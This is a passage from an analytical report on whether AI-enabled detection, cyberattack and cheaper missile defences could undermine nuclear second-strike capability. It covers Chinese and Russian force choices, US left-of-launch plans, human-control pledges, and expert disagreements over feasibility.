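3. If they detected explosions, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

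Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

Perimeter is evidence that Soviet leaders feared losing control of their missiles, not that they feared the missiles would be found. Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because a leader unsure about an alarm could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. This is the best argument for some automation in nuclear command. However, the officers in the bunker would have had almost no way to check the sensors, so their control over the decision might have been little more than formal. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys tested public automated threats, which the Soviet Union never made.

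### Why China is building more weapons

The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that the Pentagon also says production slowed in 2024. The Stockholm institute cited in the first table estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. To grow from 620 warheads at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add an average of 76 a year, almost four times as many as in 2025.

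In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing fissile material, even though it could barely threaten the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang thinks their chief concern was whether Chinese missiles would survive an American attack and get through American missile defences.

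AI is unlikely to have been the original cause, given the dates. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its first large effort to apply machine learning to drone video, in 2017, and the Missouri researchers published their search for missile sites the same year. Chinese planners could have anticipated such systems in 2015, but accurate American warheads and interceptors already existed by then.

Some American officials and analysts think instead that China wants parity with the United States, or a force it can use to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. Beijing denies this. Its November 2025 arms control white paper says China keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires, but any government would say something similar. The halt in the 1980s is better evidence for Zhang's explanation, because China accepted a small force when it could have built a larger one.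 Acton and Panda also note that Beijing does not draw attention to its growing arsenal, which would be odd if it mainly wanted status. If the United States cut back its missile defences and China kept building at the same rate, Zhang's explanation would look much weaker.

The kinds of weapons a state buys also help distinguish between its possible motives. The table compares how well the main Chinese and Russian measures would work against three threats.

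| Measure | Detection of hidden weapons | Accurate weapons aimed at known sites | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's new silos | Helps, since silos do not rely on hiding | Helps only by using up warheads | Helps if China fills them with missiles |
| China's launch-on-warning plans | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| More Chinese warheads | Some help | Some help | Helps |
| More Chinese submarine patrols | No help | Helps | Little effect |
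| Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile | No help | Little effect | Helps |

China may have built its 320 or so silos, which anyone with satellite images can find, because it stopped trusting its mobile launchers to stay hidden. It could equally have built them to put more missiles on alert quickly. Its submarine patrols suggest that it still trusts concealment at sea, because a submarine that the enemy can find is worth little. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, apparently the first test of that type at full range. China is therefore still investing in hiding missiles at sea, even as it adds weapons that do not depend on being hidden.

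### Chinese writing about American AI

Chinese researchers worried about detection before they wrote much about AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites a 2018 article in which Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University warned that conventional precision weapons could threaten nuclear forces. In 2019 another Chinese analyst wrote that the improved American ability to detect, track and attack missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability. Both analysts treated detection and accuracy as parts of the same threat.

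In November 2026 Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. His findings, summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), include warnings that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China fears quick attacks on weapons as they leave their hiding places or begin to move, according to World Journal's Chinese-language summary, *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了*. Iran's launchers were attacked in a similar way, although American and Israeli drones could wait overhead there.

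The most widely repeated figure from the review comes from two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, who wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That is a hypothetical estimate of how fast Washington could decide, not of anyone's ability to find a Chinese launcher.

Buckley's review is good evidence that the fear exists in China's military, but weaker evidence that it drives policy, because a search for studies of AI and nuclear weapons will naturally find authors who think the subject matters. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review includes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. It also reports that two Chinese military institutes warned this year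 about false data that AI might amplify, which suggests that some Chinese researchers worry about unreliable software as well as software that works.

### China's move towards launch on warning

For about half a century China had little need for early warning, because it planned to retaliate only after an attack. Defence24's *Launch on warning* describes how this changed. In 2019 the Pentagon called launch on warning an aspiration of the Chinese military. In 2023 it reported that China was implementing it under the name "early warning counterstrike". David Logan and Phillip Saunders, two American specialists, concluded in 2025 that China had the necessary sensors, some forces ready to launch within minutes, and a command chain that could decide in time.

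China's early-warning sensors include between three and five satellites and at least seven large radars with a reported range of about 4,000 kilometres. An intercontinental warhead travels at roughly seven kilometres a second, so the radars would give about ten minutes' notice. If a satellite raised an alarm, Chinese officers would have to wait for the radars to confirm it and then have less than ten minutes to decide and launch. With so few satellites, losing one could leave the system blind, and in a crisis a broken satellite might look like the start of an attack. Chinese analysts say the country needs more sensors.

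This change is the strongest sign in China's conduct that its leaders doubt how much of their force would survive an attack. CSIS's calculations suggest this doubt is justified, but most of the vulnerability is in fixed garrisons and silos, which the United States can already find without AI. Better detection of dispersed launchers would add to the existing pressure to launch early.

### Russia's new delivery systems

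In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a set of new weapons, including a glider that can manoeuvre on its way to a target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He presented them as a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences. The designs fit that explanation. The torpedo avoids interceptors in space, but it does not make the submarine that carries it harder to find.

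Russia's published nuclear policy of 2020 lists the military dangers that its deterrent is meant to counter. The list includes missile defences, precision and hypersonic weapons, attack drones and weapons in space, but not AI. Russian planners may worry about AI in private, but Russia continues to buy mobile missiles and missile submarines, which would make little sense if its leaders expected both to become easy to find.

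Status probably matters more to Moscow than to Beijing. Acton and Panda write that Russia considers parity with the United States politically important, and that nuclear arms control is perhaps the only area in which Washington treats it as an equal. That could explain why Russia would match an American build-up warhead for warhead, but missile defence is a better explanation for its nuclear-powered torpedo.

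### American plans for AI and for attacks before launch

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has said it wants AI to improve decision-making. Scharre and Depp mention work on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape the information leaders use to make them.

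Plans to stop missiles before launch bear more directly on detection. American officials call such operations "left of launch", meaning before the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. It originally covered methods such as cyberattack and sabotage. A 2019 missile defence review then included attacks on launchers alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned at the time that Russia and China would not regard this as defensive. They have good reason not to, because destroying a launcher just before it fires takes the same sensors and weapons as a first strike.

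Private companies supply some of the forecasting software. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were correct. That average is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a rare event such as preparations for a nuclear launch. The company says that it once helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. If that is true, the same kind of program could prevent a pre-emptive attack or prompt one, depending on whether its forecast was right.

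American spending suggests that Washington still trusts its hidden forces. Acton and Panda cite a projected cost of $946 billion for nuclear modernisation through 2034. The plan keeps the force at about its current size and structure and includes new missile submarines. The officials who chose it know the results of classified American research on submarine detection. But habit and shipyard jobs also keep such programmes going. Acton and Panda also think that Chinese use of AI in surveillance may yet threaten those submarines, or at least appear to.

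### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never before publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, no official talks on the subject followed.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that, as of September, there were still no agreed definitions of human control and no way to hold a state to its promise.

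Later that month Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A week earlier, American and Chinese experts had proposed more specific measures: putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The experts worried that if an AI system interfered with one country's nuclear command network, its government might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

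The Shenzhen meeting in November added little. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Such an agreement would cover more than nuclear weapons, but one official's remark is much weaker than a joint text.

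All of these promises concern decisions to use force. The United States could keep them all and still use AI to track each Chinese launcher, as long as a person gave the order to fire. Kimball also calls for regular reports on military AI, independent audits, automatic "firebreaks" to block escalation, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. Ending those plans would give leaders more time to check an alarm, but it is also the hardest of these steps for a state that fears detection, since it would have to trust its weapons to survive an attack.

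### Proposals to limit detection itself

The oldest proposal of this kind is the submarine sanctuary, an area of sea where states agree not to hunt each other's missile submarines. The Soviet Union suggested such zones in arms control talks in the early 1980s. The United States did not agree, and its navy was planning to send attack submarines into the same waters.

A sanctuary is difficult to verify because intruding submarines are also hard to find. In the earlier example, a defender's sensors needed 20 days on average to find an attack submarine in protected waters, so one that entered for only five days would have about a 22 per cent chance of being caught. Better sensors would raise that figure, but a state that can reliably find intruders has less need of a treaty to keep them out. An attacker that decided to break the agreement would also know where to look, and halving the search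 area roughly halves the time needed to find a submarine. A Chinese sanctuary would raise further problems because much of it would probably lie in the South China Sea, where several other states have claims and their own reasons to track submarines.

A limit on radar satellites would be easier to check, because other states can count satellites in orbit. MacDonald estimates that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 of them, which gives a rough idea of where a limit might matter. But commercial companies already operate dozens of radar satellites for customers who monitor floods, ships and crops, and a limit would have to cover their images too. It would also not cover the software, which a state can improve without launching anything.

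Arms control depends on detection. The 1991 START treaty confined mobile missiles to declared areas in peacetime and required each side to display its launchers in the open on request, so that the other side's satellites could count them. A ban on watching mobile launchers would make such a treaty much harder to verify. States could try to allow occasional counting but forbid continuous tracking, though the same satellites can do both.

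Capping warheads may be a more practical way to limit what detection can achieve. Even with continuous tracking and fast submarine-launched missiles, an attacker would need about eight warheads for each moving launcher, according to the earlier calculation. Acton and Panda expect the United States to begin its own build-up by loading reserve warheads onto existing missiles. Every 400 added would let it attack another 50 Chinese or Russian launchers, if it knew where they were. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile but could not easily measure how well a secret detector works. Since New START expired, no treaty has provided for such inspections, and the Shenzhen declaration announced no talks on a new treaty.

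## Expert assessments of more advanced AI

Submarines, silos and treaties last for decades, so governments have to plan for AI that does not exist yet. Nobody can test such systems, so the only evidence is the judgement of people who study nuclear weapons or AI, and few of them know both fields well. Most doubt that AI will make a disarming strike safe for the attacker, but they disagree about what a state with a large lead in AI could do.

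### RAND's workshops in 2017

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation held three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might change the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The participants included AI researchers, nuclear weapons specialists and American officials. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three schools of thought. "Complacents" believed that finding hidden launchers would be too hard even for advanced AI, because data are scarce and decoys are convincing. "Alarmists" believed that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it worked badly, because an adversary only had to believe that it worked. "Subversionists" thought the outcome would depend on how easily an adversary could fool the AI.

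At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could allow a state to track and target its adversary's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that generate fake images, disagreed. It argued that most machine learning systems are inherently open to deception, and that a state could exploit this to hide its launchers.

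Geist and Lohn concluded that even if AI only modestly improved a state's ability to combine data about the location of enemy missiles, it might substantially undermine the enemy's sense of security. They thought a nearly effective tracking system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. Chinese military writers later expressed fear of a tracking ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated, which fits this prediction.

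Earlier RAND modelling also showed that, even with better tracking, an attacker would need several warheads to be confident of destroying one moving launcher. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, it would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, but the attacker would have to move them towards the launchers first, which the defender would probably notice and find extremely alarming. Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

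The workshops are a useful record of arguments, but they produced no probabilities. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the complacent view may have had too few defenders.

### Three ways to prevent retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed more advanced AI with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think all three ways of preventing retaliation (destroying the forces, disabling the command system and intercepting the missiles) will remain very hard.

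The experts doubt, for familiar reasons, that an attacker could destroy the defender's nuclear forces. The attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender used cheap measures such as decoys and netting.

A nuclear command system would be difficult to disable because it has many parts, some of them deep underground. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would probably need continuous access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the defender might interpret any intrusion as the start of a war. The attacker could not test its software on the real network, and the accuracy of a simulation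 would be limited by what the attacker knew about a secret system. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation, because British submarine commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

Missile defence has to detect and track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals can hide what their decoys look like or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state could also deliver a weapon by underwater drone or smuggle one in.

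### How the three methods combine

An attacker could use missile defence and cyberattack to make up for imperfect detection. CSIS estimated that up to 30 Chinese warheads might survive an American attack in the 2030s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that the United States has 44 interceptors for such warheads, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing seven interceptors at each of 30 warheads would take 210 interceptors and, if misses were independent, give about an 89 per cent chance of stopping them all.

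If each warhead travelled with ten identical-looking decoys, the same protection would take 2,310 interceptors. Software that could rule out nine decoys in ten would reduce that to 420, provided that it never mistook a warhead for a decoy. This is one of the areas where better AI might matter most, but the attacker would have to trust the software without having seen the real decoys.

A cyberattack could help an attacker mainly by delaying the order to retaliate. Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, while missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. With a further delay, the attacker could destroy more silos before their missiles launched. But a few hours' delay would help little against the defender's submarines, since even in an example from Stefanick that favours the hunter, finding one took about two months on average.

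### The case for much cheaper weapons

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who used to evaluate AI models, is much less confident that deterrence will last. In June 2026 he argued that a disarming strike has been infeasible because the necessary equipment costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. He expects costs to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would allow the leading state to build radar satellites, underwater drones and missile defences at the same time. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this.

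His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to offset a weapon the other side adds. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. He then supposes that AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000, which makes it cheaper than the missile. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one. The table applies smaller reductions to the same invented prices. The last column assumes that each missile takes three interceptors, since the United States has usually needed several.

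| Fall in the cost of an interceptor | One interceptor | Three interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $30 million |
| Two- to threefold | $3.3–5 million | $10–15 million |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $3 million |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $300,000 |

A tenfold reduction would only bring the two sides level at one interceptor per missile, and the defence would still lose if it needed three.

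Defending with interceptors in orbit is harder, because most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that assumes very advanced AI, says it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many more for a missile that climbs faster. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors, which by that figure could stop at most 62 such missiles launched together from one area. If each extra missile cost $50 million, an interceptor would have to cost less than about $31,000 for countering the missile to cost no more than building it.

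A first strike makes the defence's task easier. If it destroyed nine in ten of the rival's missiles on the ground, the defence would need only about 160 interceptors for each missile the rival added, and could afford to pay about $310,000 per interceptor. Pimpale's case is therefore strongest when cheap defences only have to stop the missiles that survive a good first strike.

### How much of the cost AI could remove

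Pimpale examines two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Judging by their accounts, costs would fall only two- to threefold even if AI made everything except production free. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by 70 to 80 per cent. Some production spending goes on engineers and quality checks, but much of it pays for welding, assembly and materials.

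His best example is the star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because makers have to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales. Mass production would spread those costs over many more units even without AI, so AI can save less on a very large order. A factory making its fifty-thousandth interceptor has already paid for the design and spends mostly on materials, machines and workers.

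The attacker's savings also matter only relative to the rival's. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If American costs fell tenfold and Chinese costs fell fivefold, the United States would gain only a twofold advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would eventually fall too far behind. Winter-Levy doubts that economic strength alone would subdue these countries. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success coercing it.

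### Factories, launches and tests

Pimpale accepts that even with unlimited intelligence, progress would eventually have to wait for experiments. If a new interceptor takes ten years, four for design and six for building and testing, then AI that did all the design work instantly would still leave six years of work. AI could also reduce the number of tests by improving simulations, but a military would want real tests before relying on the interceptor to defend its cities.

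He estimates that a state could go from a sufficient lead in AI to a working first-strike capability in two to five years. Acton and Panda, however, think a major expansion of the American nuclear industry would take decades even with unlimited money. The official goal is to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, but Los Alamos, the only site now making them, has recently made fewer than ten a year. Even at 80 a year, producing the 700 warheads needed to attack China's new silos would take almost nine years. The United States has nearly 2,000 warheads in storage, so slow production would matter mainly in a long arms race.

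Satellites and interceptors do not need plutonium, and companies already build and launch satellites quickly. Even so, 100,000 interceptors would be about 17 times the number of working satellites SpaceX had in April 2024. The Trump administration expected its Golden Dome missile defence to take three years to build, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous.

### Whether a rival could respond in time

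A rival would have several years to react to such a programme. By the Pentagon's estimates, China added about 100 warheads a year between 2020 and 2024. At that rate it could add another 200 to 500 in the two to five years Pimpale allows. It could also keep more submarines at sea and more launchers away from their garrisons. Pimpale replies that the leading state could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next one. This argument is more convincing for software than for tunnels and trucks, which the leader would have to find again each time.

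A visible build-up would also undermine the attack Pimpale considers most feasible, a surprise strike in peacetime. The strike relies on mobile launchers being in their garrisons and most submarines being in port, so that the attacker has to search for only a few submarines at sea. But a government that had watched its rival launch tens of thousands of interceptors would probably not leave its launchers in their garrisons. The attacker could disguise part of the programme, for example by presenting weapons in orbit as data centres, but a spy might expose it.

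Winter-Levy worries more about a sudden improvement in software, which a rival might not notice in time to respond. He says the important question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Very rapid progress could therefore leave one side exposed for a time. But the state with the advantage would still have to test its system, change its war plans and persuade a president to trust the system, and these steps usually take much longer than a technical breakthrough.

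### Chinese surveillance and tracking by phone

Most of these writers imagine the United States searching for other countries' nuclear forces. Acton and Panda warn about Chinese surveillance of American submarines in only one sentence, without specifying a sensor or date. Their point that AI might only appear to threaten the submarines is important because American planners might respond to a Chinese claim they could not check.

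Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI combined with hacked phones, drones and space sensors already provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets. He counts submarines and many missiles among these targets. He compares this ability with American car insurers' phone apps, which let an insurer learn how fast a customer drives, where the customer goes and whether a teenager is at the wheel.

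The comparison with drivers tracked through a phone app works best for careless launcher crews. A driver willingly installs the app in return for a discount, and the phone reports its position all day. A missile crew has strong reasons to leave its phones behind, and a submarine on patrol is out of reach of any phone network. But an attacker could learn a lot from the phones of relatives, suppliers and guards. Bracken also expects no technological advantage to last long, because rivals copy it or find a way to counter it.

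### What the disagreements depend on

None of these writers thinks that better detection alone would be enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects AI to push American technology years or even centuries ahead of its rivals', but gives a strategy based only on finding and destroying nuclear weapons a low chance of success. The writers disagree about the size of the AI lead, the speed of industry and the limits of sensors.

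| Question | Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker track every submarine? | Yes, with enough satellites and drones | Very unlikely | Mostly physics, partly cost |
| Can it disable command systems? | Long enough to delay a launch | Perhaps long enough to gain time | AI progress and secret details of the networks |
| Can it intercept the surviving missiles? | Yes, if interceptors become cheap | Not against a large or varied attack | Physics, cost and the quality of decoys |
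| Can the rival adapt in time? | Probably not, if the AI lead is large | Probably, unless progress is very fast | AI progress and the speed of construction |

Lower costs could partly compensate for the physical limits on detecting submarines. AI cannot make a quiet submarine louder, but a state that could build underwater drones for a tenth of the price could afford ten times as many. That might make Stefanick's 100,000 drones affordable, though they would still have to signal to one another without alerting the submarine.

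The sceptics partly rely on the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent assessments would be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite Stefanick on submarines, MacDonald on launchers and Geist on deception. Pimpale relies heavily on Lieber and Press, and describes his own analysis as qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret.

### The years before any capability exists

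Pimpale and his critics largely agree about the risks of the transition. He expects that states that fear for their deterrent will build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites long before anyone finishes the projects he describes. Winter-Levy adds that crews may drive their launchers faster and use their radios less, which would make accidents more likely. If a five-year build-up added a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the total added risk would be about 5 per cent, whether or not the finished system worked.

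Participants in the RAND workshops thought the greatest danger would come just after AI first made something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely. Horowitz's explanation is that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it after it has improved. An early version of a launcher detector could therefore make its owner too confident and its rival too frightened. If the detector later improved, a leader who distrusted it might be slower to act on its output.

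The state that is behind also has a reason to act early. Pimpale lists sabotage of AI training, disruption of chip supplies and, at the extreme, attacks on data centres, and says these would work only before the lead became too large. Because software leaves few outward signs, the lagging state could not tell how much time it had left. A treaty might remove the pressure, but Pimpale doubts that the leading state would give up its advantage. Lalwani recommends that officials be careful about boasting that their country must be first to build a wonder weapon, a smaller step that needs no agreement.
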